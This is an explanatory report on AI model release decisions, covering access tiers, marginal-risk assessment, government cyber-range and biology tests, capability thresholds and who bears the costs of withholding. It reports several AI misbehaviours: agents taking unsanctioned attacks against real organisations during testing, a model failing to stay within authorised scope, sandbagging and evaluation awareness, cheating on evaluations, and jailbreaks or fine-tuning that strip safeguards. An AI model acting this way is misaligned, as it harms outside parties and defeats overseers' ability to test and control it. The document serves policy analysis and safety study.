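# Withholding a powerful AI model from some users or releasing it widely: how developers can decide

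## What a developer can choose between

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about who may use a new model and on what terms. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer's computers adjust during training. If the developer publishes the file, anyone with enough computing power can run the model. The developer can instead keep the file on its own servers and let people send questions and get answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software query the model. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time), favour keeping the weights closed, while Nvidia and Meta favour publishing them.

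Withholding means keeping a finished model, or some of its capabilities, from people the developer would otherwise offer it to. Language models were mostly open until 2019, and limits on access became more common afterwards, according to the timeline in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News). Days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) had reported a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public at all.

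### Dual use

A technology is dual use when the same capability serves both helpful and harmful ends. For example, suppose a bank's login program copies a visitor's input into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits. A model that reads the code can spot the missing check and write an input that overflows the space, which proves that the flaw is real. The bank's engineer can use that proof to fix the flaw, but an attacker who asks the same question about the code gets the same proof and, with more work, may use it to break in.

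Even a published fix helps attackers as well as defenders, because it shows attackers where to look in copies that nobody has updated yet. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of one restricted release, describes defenders and attackers as searching for the same flaws, so every disclosure that helps defenders also informs attackers. Training a model to lose its ability to find flaws would probably damage its ability to write good software. Anthropic attributes the security ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model to general competence with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its vulnerabilities.

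Shevlane (2022) describes two levels of dual use in *Structured Access*. People can misuse a system directly, and they can also modify one that its designers meant only for good purposes. A developer therefore has to consider both what users will ask a model to do and what they could turn it into. Forms of access differ most in how far they let users modify the model.

### Five forms of access

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can change or withdraw |
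|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment only | Its own staff and systems | All activity on its machines, if it has built the tools | Everything |
| Selected partners | Organisations it picks | Queries and answers, if it hosts the model | Safeguards, limits, any partner's access |
| Trusted access by application | Applicants whose identity and purpose it has checked | Queries and answers, tied to a known user | The extra capabilities, or the user's whole account |
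| Broad release with safeguards | The general public or any paying customer | Queries and answers, in very large volume | Safeguards, limits, accounts, the model itself |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing that happens on other people's machines | Future versions only |

Internal deployment gives the developer the most control over access, but the model is still in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. Once a model enters internal use, OpenAI's employees can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to the Chinese news summary in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The same summary describes a "Control Room" that can stop further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. A model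 with live access to company systems can do a good deal in that time, and stopping it does not undo what it has already sent or changed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Outside researchers also cannot study the model and may not know that it exists.

A developer's control over selected partners depends largely on whether they connect to its servers or receive a copy of the model. It can cut off a partner that uses its servers, but if it hands over the files it has to rely on promises, since, as Solaiman points out, it cannot fully monitor for shared passwords, shared screens or weights sent on to a friend. Weights can also leak before a planned release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

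Under trusted access, users start the selection by applying, and the developer checks who they are and what they want before unlocking capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. OpenAI ran an early, similar system for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It approved users and the applications they built, and sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned (such as spam) and those it judged case by case.

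Broad release relies on safeguards, meaning the training, filters, monitoring and account checks that block or limit harmful uses. A developer can combine it with a narrower release. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, with safeguards against infrastructure hacking and sensitive biological questions. On the same day, it offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

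A developer that releases a model's weights openly loses control of every copy that others download. Toh and Jain list what a developer can do only while it hosts the model: monitor use, impose rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. Safeguards trained into the weights don't make up for this loss, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further on new examples, and this can remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore little evidence of how safe altered versions are. Hosted models can be attacked this way too. Other researchers stripped protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold, but in that case the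 host could detect the attack and shut the account.

Toh and Jain oppose open weights for frontier models but grant that they have real benefits. People can run an open model privately, adapt it to languages that large firms neglect, audit it without needing permission, and depend less on a few suppliers.

A developer can move from a closed option to a more open one at any time, and can step back from any option except open weights. Stepping back only partly undoes a release, because the developer can't recall answers the model has already given, and customers can use a large enough collection of them to train an imitation. The difficulty of undoing a release is a good reason to start closed when evidence is thin, but not a decisive one, because waiting also does irreversible harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a formal model of release to argue that withholding delays only those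 who lack another route to a comparable capability. If well-resourced attackers find substitutes (other models or tools that do about the same job) faster than scattered defenders can, withholding mainly delays the defenders.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of this language comes from Shevlane and Solaiman. Shevlane defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that prevents harmful use and stops the user from getting around the limits by modifying or reproducing the system. Preventing harmful use requires *use controls*. These can be technical, such as a filter, or procedural, such as vetting customers and turning away anyone who wants medical diagnoses from a model unfit to give them. Stopping users from getting around the limits requires *modification and reproduction controls*, such as refusing to publish the weights and protecting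 them from theft.

The definition rests on the observation that software is both information people can copy and a tool people can use. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane argues that releasing part of the information works badly for dual-use technology, because no partial disclosure limits users to good uses. Microsoft researchers tried it with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate replies with what was published, but those who found replacement code online had the full chatbot.

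Solaiman arranged the systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 along a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open, where the developer also publishes the training data and other components. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control. Most of the levels describe how a model reaches its users. Developers decide separately whether to admit only some people, which is called gating, and they can combine it with hosting or, less reliably, with downloads. Partner programmes, trusted access and broad release can all use the same API.

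Critics object that structured access lets a few companies decide who gets powerful technology, and that those companies have products to sell. Shevlane concedes that commercial motives played a role in the GPT-3 arrangement. He replies that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but doesn't give them a say in how everyone else uses it. That is true, but it doesn't make the developer's control legitimate, and Shevlane looks to governments or independent bodies to provide that legitimacy. Toh and Jain go further and propose that regulatory bodies run the access tiers.

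### How "staged release" changed its meaning

Staged release now means widening access in planned steps and using the time between them to look for problems. When OpenAI staged the release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, each step released a larger model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published the smallest of the four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. Weights could not be withdrawn once they were on the internet, so the caution lay in releasing the weaker models first. Shevlane does not count this as structured access, because the small models were worse at everything, harmful or not, and nobody could control what users did with them.

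Two years later, the focus had begun to shift from which model sizes to release to who should get access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, recommended outside audits during a staged release, with a neutral third party choosing who gets early access. Such a "staged release board" would also reassure auditors that they could publish unflattering results without losing their access.

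By 2026, each stage of a staged release usually meant giving the model to a particular group of users. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release, compares public release with a "pre-release" that gives the newest model only to defenders and leaves adversaries one generation behind. Unlike GPT-2's first users, the first users now get the model's full capability, but the developer can revoke their access. Because the risk at each stage has changed, advice based on GPT-2's release only partly applies.

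### Delay, restriction and cancellation

News reports use "withholding", "holding back" and "delaying" for decisions with different effects. A delay means that the intended users get the model later. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. A restriction means that some people get the model, or all of its capabilities, and others do not, possibly with no end date. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* records that Anthropic barred Chinese and Russian firms from Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview. A decision can be both a delay and a restriction. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. The general public had to wait,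 while a handful of organisations had access before the public version came out.

Cancelling a version means never releasing it. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* described this as a delay. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the earlier version as scrapped. For customers who wanted a better Astra, the cancellation was in effect a delay of about two months. Anyone weighing the drawbacks of a cancellation should therefore check when a comparable model became available.

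### Reasons for withholding

The most familiar reason to withhold a model is that users might misuse it. Anthropic postponed some launches in 2026 because its safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Restricting access can help because most of the danger comes from a minority of users.

Limiting who can use a model helps much less when the risk comes from the model's own conduct. Bloomberg quoted OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Well-meaning customers and OpenAI's own staff would face that problem as much as a criminal would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the same distinction between misuse and loss of control. He writes that the risk of misuse depends on safeguards and how developers test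 them, while the risk of loss of control depends on training, inspection of the model, and developers' willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Weak security is a third reason, but withholding a model does little by itself to fix it, because a thief who copies the weights has the model even if it was never released. Scripps News reports that Anthropic used its pause partly to set up computing systems that protect weights better.

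Sometimes the people who decide have not agreed. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, some of whom thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Anonymous accounts of a dispute are poor evidence of how dangerous a model is, but better evidence that a company lacks a shared standard for deciding.

Public explanations blur these reasons. Japan Today attributed the GPT-6.1 decision to "security concerns", though OpenAI's stated reason was conduct. The difference matters because what would end the withholding depends on the reason. It could be better filters, more training of the model, stronger servers, or a way to reach a decision.

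A developer choosing among the five forms of access first has to find out the marginal risk of release, which is the harm it would add to what people can already do with substitutes. Then it can ask who would bear the burden under each option, compare the options using numbers where it has them, and decide whether to give access to selected defenders or a wider public. Its own staff may dispute the choice, and a government may overrule it. If it restricts the model, it also needs to know what would justify lifting the restriction.

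## Finding out what release would add

Suppose a hundred people try to break into poorly defended company networks. With ordinary hacking tools, 5 succeed; with the best model already on sale, 15 do; and with the new model, 20 do. The marginal risk of releasing the new model is 5 more break-ins if all of these people can buy the older model, and 15 more if none of them can. The developer can measure the new model's success rate in its own laboratory, but the marginal risk also depends on what else these people could use, which a test of the new model doesn't measure.

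Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step procedure that draws on threat modelling in computer security. An assessor first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without the model and the defences that already work against it. Next, the assessor looks for evidence that the model adds to that risk. The assessor then considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and finally writes down the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

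The procedure was new enough in 2024 that little published work met its standard. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also applied the procedure to two risks from open-weight models and got different answers, which a single danger rating for a whole model would have hidden. They judged the marginal risk from automated searching for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools for it and defenders could use the same models. The marginal risk from faked sexual images of real people was considerable, because anyone could fine-tune an open image generator on a particular person and no good defence existed or seemed likely soon.

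The low rating for flaw-finding depended on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. That assumption was reasonable in early 2024, but a developer in late 2026 has to redo the steps rather than copy the rating.

The choice of baseline can also mislead. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, many small additions can produce a large change without any one release looking dangerous. Developers would expose this by reporting how much has been added since a fixed earlier date, alongside what the new model adds over today's best substitute. A closed release is not automatically a safe baseline for judging an open one either, because the safeguards on hosted models also fail, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

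Even a good estimate of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model widely. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits, leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model, and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of yet.

### Naming the capability and its users

"Cyber capability" is too broad to assess. Researchers often group threats that need separate analysis, such as writing malware and finding flaws, and one model can substitute for another well on some tasks but poorly on others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives the example of a model that can replace another for discovering vulnerabilities but not for breaking into a network on its own or getting fixes installed. A usable description specifies a task, a target and a user, such as "someone with two years of security experience could take over a small company's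 network without expert help."

The same ability adds different amounts for different users. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sorts its short hacking tasks by the human experience they normally require. The tiers run from people with a technical background but little security knowledge, through apprentices (one to three years of experience) and practitioners (three to ten), to experts (more than ten). A model that solves expert tasks gives a data analyst with little security knowledge an entirely new ability. An intelligence agency that already employs such experts mostly gains speed and cheaper labour, though at a large enough scale those gains could matter more than the analyst's new ability.

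### Testing with safeguards off, then on

The developer first tests the model with safeguards off to learn the most it can do. Someone who stole the weights, or a user who found a way past the filters, would have access to those capabilities. The developer then tests with safeguards on to measure what an ordinary customer could get. The difference between the two results is the protection the safeguards provide, which a developer planning a broad release is relying on.

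A model's safeguards can provide very little protection. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Closed models have much better protection, but attackers are improving too. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. Safeguard tests therefore need people who try hard to get through, not just a list of obviously harmful questions.

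The results of the first round depend heavily on how much computing the testers allow. A model works through a hacking task by writing out plans, commands and notes, which testers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the standard limit was 2.5 million tokens per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of computing and did not level off. A model's failure under one limit is therefore weak evidence that it would also fail for a patient attacker with more money.

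### Bringing in outside testers

A developer can test a model earlier and with fuller access than anyone else, but it also has a product to sell. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 66.6% for the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, which reported those scores, said the caution might be justified but saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in announcing a dangerous model and then withholding it. Tests by outsiders are the best way to address that suspicion.

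AISI's main test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks. Its corporate range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines across four subnetworks, and the attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. The model starts with a foothold on the network but no passwords, and it has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

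Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* from April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computer systems before reaching the industrial part.

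In May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later version from the same model's training. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times between them, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 more than a third of the time. The results are much stronger evidence that both companies' models can complete the attack than that one is better at it. They also show that an assessment of an early checkpoint can be out of date by launch.

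The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended one because it had no security staff or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. Most importantly, nobody planted a route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. In results published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2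 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, for about 15 hours of work.

The Zero Energy simulation had no human or AI team responding to the intrusion, no cloud services and no real users. The testers had also switched off one of Windows' stronger protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.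 But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. Many real networks have worse security than the simulated one, so not every difference between them made the test easier than a real attack.

Outside testing carries its own dangers. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain, and tightened security on its test systems. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. A developer that gives outside testers a model with its safeguards disabled has to check that their test systems can contain it.

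### How soon a substitute appeared

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's original result within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI already offered GPT-5.5 to the public while Mythos Preview was still restricted. The gap between the two models was also within the margin of error on AISI's narrower hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this to mean the gains were not limited to one model family.

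This weakens the case for withholding Mythos Preview for long, but by less than the matching scores suggest. Taking over a simulated office network is a different task from finding unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems, which was Anthropic's main worry. GPT-5.5 also ran on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could filter requests and close accounts. A company checking its own network could probably get much of what it needed from GPT-5.5, but the model was a poor substitute for an attacker who couldn't get past OpenAI's safeguards.

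Open-weight models are the most important substitute for attackers because nobody can filter or withdraw them. To measure how far they trail closed models, AISI takes an open model, finds the closed model with similar results, and counts the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models of February 2026. On the 32-step range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

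Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has put the general gap at about 4 months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave 4 to 8 months based on outside data. For hacking, the newest figure is a lag of 4 to 6 months, from AISI reporting that Haigh cited in December 2026. Haigh concluded that open models comparable to Astra will probably arrive during 2027.

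Lower cost makes open models even more attractive. A full-length attempt on the 32-step range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

A developer shouldn't rely on the lag to predict when open models will catch up with a particular model. Counting 4 to 7 months from Mythos Preview's announcement in April 2026 gives August to November, but AISI warned that its measurements could not predict when open models would repeat that model's jump. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the strongest open-weight model on hacking but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The lag may also depend on the release decision, because imitators have fewer answers to train on when few people can query a model. Lags measured on publicly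 released models may therefore be too short for a withheld one.

### A trial with people

AISI's ranges test what a model can do alone. For biological weapons, the usual worry is that a model could help someone with little training do laboratory work that used to take years to learn. Models score very well on written biology tests, often better than experts, but growing cells or assembling DNA also takes hands-on practice.

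Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received the goals of each task but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

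The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished all three, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps on average. Assembling DNA went badly, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

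The trial is good evidence against treating a high test score as a measure of danger, since the written tests alone would have led people to expect the AI group to do much better. But it is weak evidence that the models were harmless, because so few people finished. The 95% confidence interval on the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

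The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models. The models that gave wrong DNA sequences in mid-2025 were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and a newer model that gave correct ones would remove one of the participants' obstacles. People have also had another year to learn how to get useful help from AI. The trial didn't include trained biologists, who could recognise and fix wrong answers and might get more out of a model's more advanced knowledge.

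The comparison group is also out of date for a release decision. Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI, so they measured what the models of 2025 added to the internet. A developer in late 2026 needs to know what its new model adds to the internet and every model people can already use. The right trial would give one group the new model and the other group the best available substitute. It would have to be big enough to detect a modest effect on rare successes, which is expensive when each person does eight weeks of laboratory work, and the developer may have to decide before it has the result.

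### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety policies already define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger protections become necessary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels for hacking (the definitions below follow the 2025 version). Anthropic uses two levels, CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons.

| Level | What the model could do | What the developer needs |
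|---|---|---|
| High (OpenAI) | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful flaws | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release |
| Critical (OpenAI) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | The same, with safeguards already in place during development |
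| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon | Real-time filters on dangerous requests, checks on who is exempt from them, and protection of the weights against theft |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Significantly help more capable groups to make new weapons, with the potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes | Protections strong enough for better-funded and more skilled opponents |

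OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and called this a precaution. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. AISI's later results on Zero Energy support that rating for both Astra models, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*. Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which is close to the second half of the Critical definition. The Critical threshold determined what protections GPT-6 Astra needed but did not forbid its release, and OpenAI released it with the riskiest uses blocked.

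Words like "significantly" leave much to the developer's judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but still judged that it had not reached CB-2. These statements are consistent because CB-2 is about new weapons of extreme destructiveness, but another assessor with the same evidence could have reached a different judgement.

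A threshold also describes what a model can do regardless of what else is available, while marginal risk depends on the alternatives. Four months after OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short hacking tasks, so anyone could download a model about as good at those tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex was as capable as before, but withholding it would have prevented less harm. A model below every threshold can also add risk if it is the first to offer a harmful ability that no policy has named. Developers therefore need to compare a model with both the thresholds and the available alternatives.

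### Stating the doubt

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave better during a test than it would in ordinary use, or might do a task worse than it could, which is called sandbagging. Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that it had tested in a sealed-off environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

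Evaluation awareness weakens some test results more than others. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it can break into that network, even if it knew it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may not have tried. Evaluation awareness weakens tests of conduct most, because a model that follows its instructions when it recognises a test may not do so elsewhere. That matters for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because of its conduct.

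Successes need checking as well. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a shortcut in the test set-up has shown some skill, but perhaps not the one the testers wanted to measure. Someone has to read the record of what the model did before relying much on its score.

A useful assessment states its conclusion along with which checkpoint the testers used, whether safeguards were on, how much computing they allowed, how many attempts they made, and which substitute they compared the model with. It separates what the testers looked for and did not find from what they never tested. The people who decide on release also need to see any assumption that would reverse the conclusion if it proved false, such as that no open-weight model will catch up before spring.

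Developers also need to know when the assessment will be out of date. AISI's forecast for Zero Energy proved wrong before the end of the year, and the NCSC now tells organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind on hacking, so a developer that restricts a model because of its hacking ability should repeat the comparison with substitutes at least that often, and immediately when a strong new rival appears.

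## Who pays for withholding and who pays for release

Marginal risk measures only the harm that a release would add. Withholding a model also harms people, usually not the same people a release would harm. For example, a bank may be unable to search its own software for flaws if the model is withheld, whereas a release could help a criminal break into a company. The table covers nine groups and how well the size of each group's loss is known.

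| Group | Cost if the developer withholds | Cost if it releases | Evidence for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users and customers | Weaker tools for work, study and programming | More exposure to fraud and hacking | No measurement of either |
| Defenders without access | Flaws in their systems stay hidden for longer | Attackers get the same tool | Complaints from banks and officials in 2026, but no count of breaches |
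| Open-source maintainers | Partners send them reports, but they have no model to help fix the flaws | Many more people send them reports | Accounts from individual maintainers |
| Small firms | No access, even if they could pay | Attacks they lack the staff to handle | Published prices, but no count of firms affected |
| Users in other countries | Dependence on a foreign company and its government | The same attacks as everyone else | A record of who had access and when, and one rough estimate for India |
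| Outside researchers | No way to check the developer's claims | Little direct cost | No measure of the research lost |
| People harmed by misuse | Attacks that defenders with the model would have stopped | Theft, extortion, faked images | Individual cases, but no total |
| The developer | Lost sales and less feedback | Blame, lawsuits, monitoring, imitators | Prices are public, but lost sales and the share of harm it bears are not |
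| Rivals | Fewer answers to learn from | A stronger competitor | Examples only |

### Banks and governments left outside

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations when it announced the model in April 2026, and several large American banks soon had access. Some banks without access questioned whether JPMorgan Chase had received an advantage, according to CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution that had the model.

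A bank outside the programme can't use the model to search its own code. It also has less time to install other people's fixes before attackers exploit the flaws those fixes repair. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) that the newest models can turn a flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, which used to take human experts days or weeks.

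European officials repeatedly asked for access. Koranyi reported in *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* that Joachim Nagel, the head of the Bundesbank, wanted all institutions to have the model, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. The European Commission and finance ministers petitioned Anthropic without success, according to CPO Magazine. In May, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that lack of access put it at a disadvantage in studying defences. Frank Elderson, who helps run the ECB's bank supervision, told banks that lacking access did not excuse inaction. CNA's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks* also reported that Japan's three largest banks would probably get the model within about two weeks.

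Some EU institutions later gained access, though not in every member state, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). In June Anthropic revoked access to its latest models, citing an American export-control order. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access while the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept the preview version.

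India was still negotiating in July. Meanwhile, its computer emergency team had set up a "war room" that used other models to look for flaws. These models offered about 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Few governments have estimated what they lack, and this estimate is rough because an overall percentage doesn't show whether the substitutes miss trivial flaws or the worst ones.

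The complaints are good evidence of exclusion but weak evidence that it caused damage, because they describe a risk rather than a breach that access would have prevented. Information sharing also reduced the loss from exclusion. Large American banks passed on what they learned to smaller ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), and the ECB encouraged them to share it with European banks too, according to National Technology News' *ECB presses banks over AI-driven cybersecurity risks*. Sharing works well for flaws in software that many banks run, since one repair by the supplier can protect all of them, but it does little for a flaw in a payment system that one bank wrote for itself.

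Most of the complainants wanted access for themselves or for similar institutions, rather than public release. Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get the model, but he thought it right to limit access for now. The European Systemic Risk Board asked for "adequate and proportionate access" for the EU and warned that admitting only certain institutions or countries would fragment Europe's single market in finance. But it expected such models to help attackers more than defenders in the short to medium term, which is a reason not to give them to everyone. The complaints therefore count more against Anthropic's choice of recipients than against withholding the model from the public. Security experts in the United States also urged the Trump administration to ease its limits on Mythos, according to BanklessTimes' *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to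 Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions* (2026).

### Small firms and open-source maintainers

Price would be an obstacle for small firms even if Anthropic admitted everyone. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7, the best model Anthropic then sold widely. A search in which the model wrote 10 million tokens would cost $1,250 for output alone, compared with $250 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic promised $100 million in credits, but those went to partners and other customers who already had access.

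Fixing the flaws that the model finds also takes money. Reuters reported that it found between several hundred and several thousand low- to moderate-risk flaws at the banks, which then had to repair in days what might once have waited for weeks. Some banks expected to take systems offline more often. The European Systemic Risk Board pointed out that many of the costs of defence, such as licences, staff and dealing with regulators, are fixed, so they burden small banks more than large ones. A small firm that gets the model but can't afford the repairs gains little more than a list of its weaknesses. Withholding the model therefore harms such firms less than you would expect from its test scores, unless somebody also pays for the repairs.

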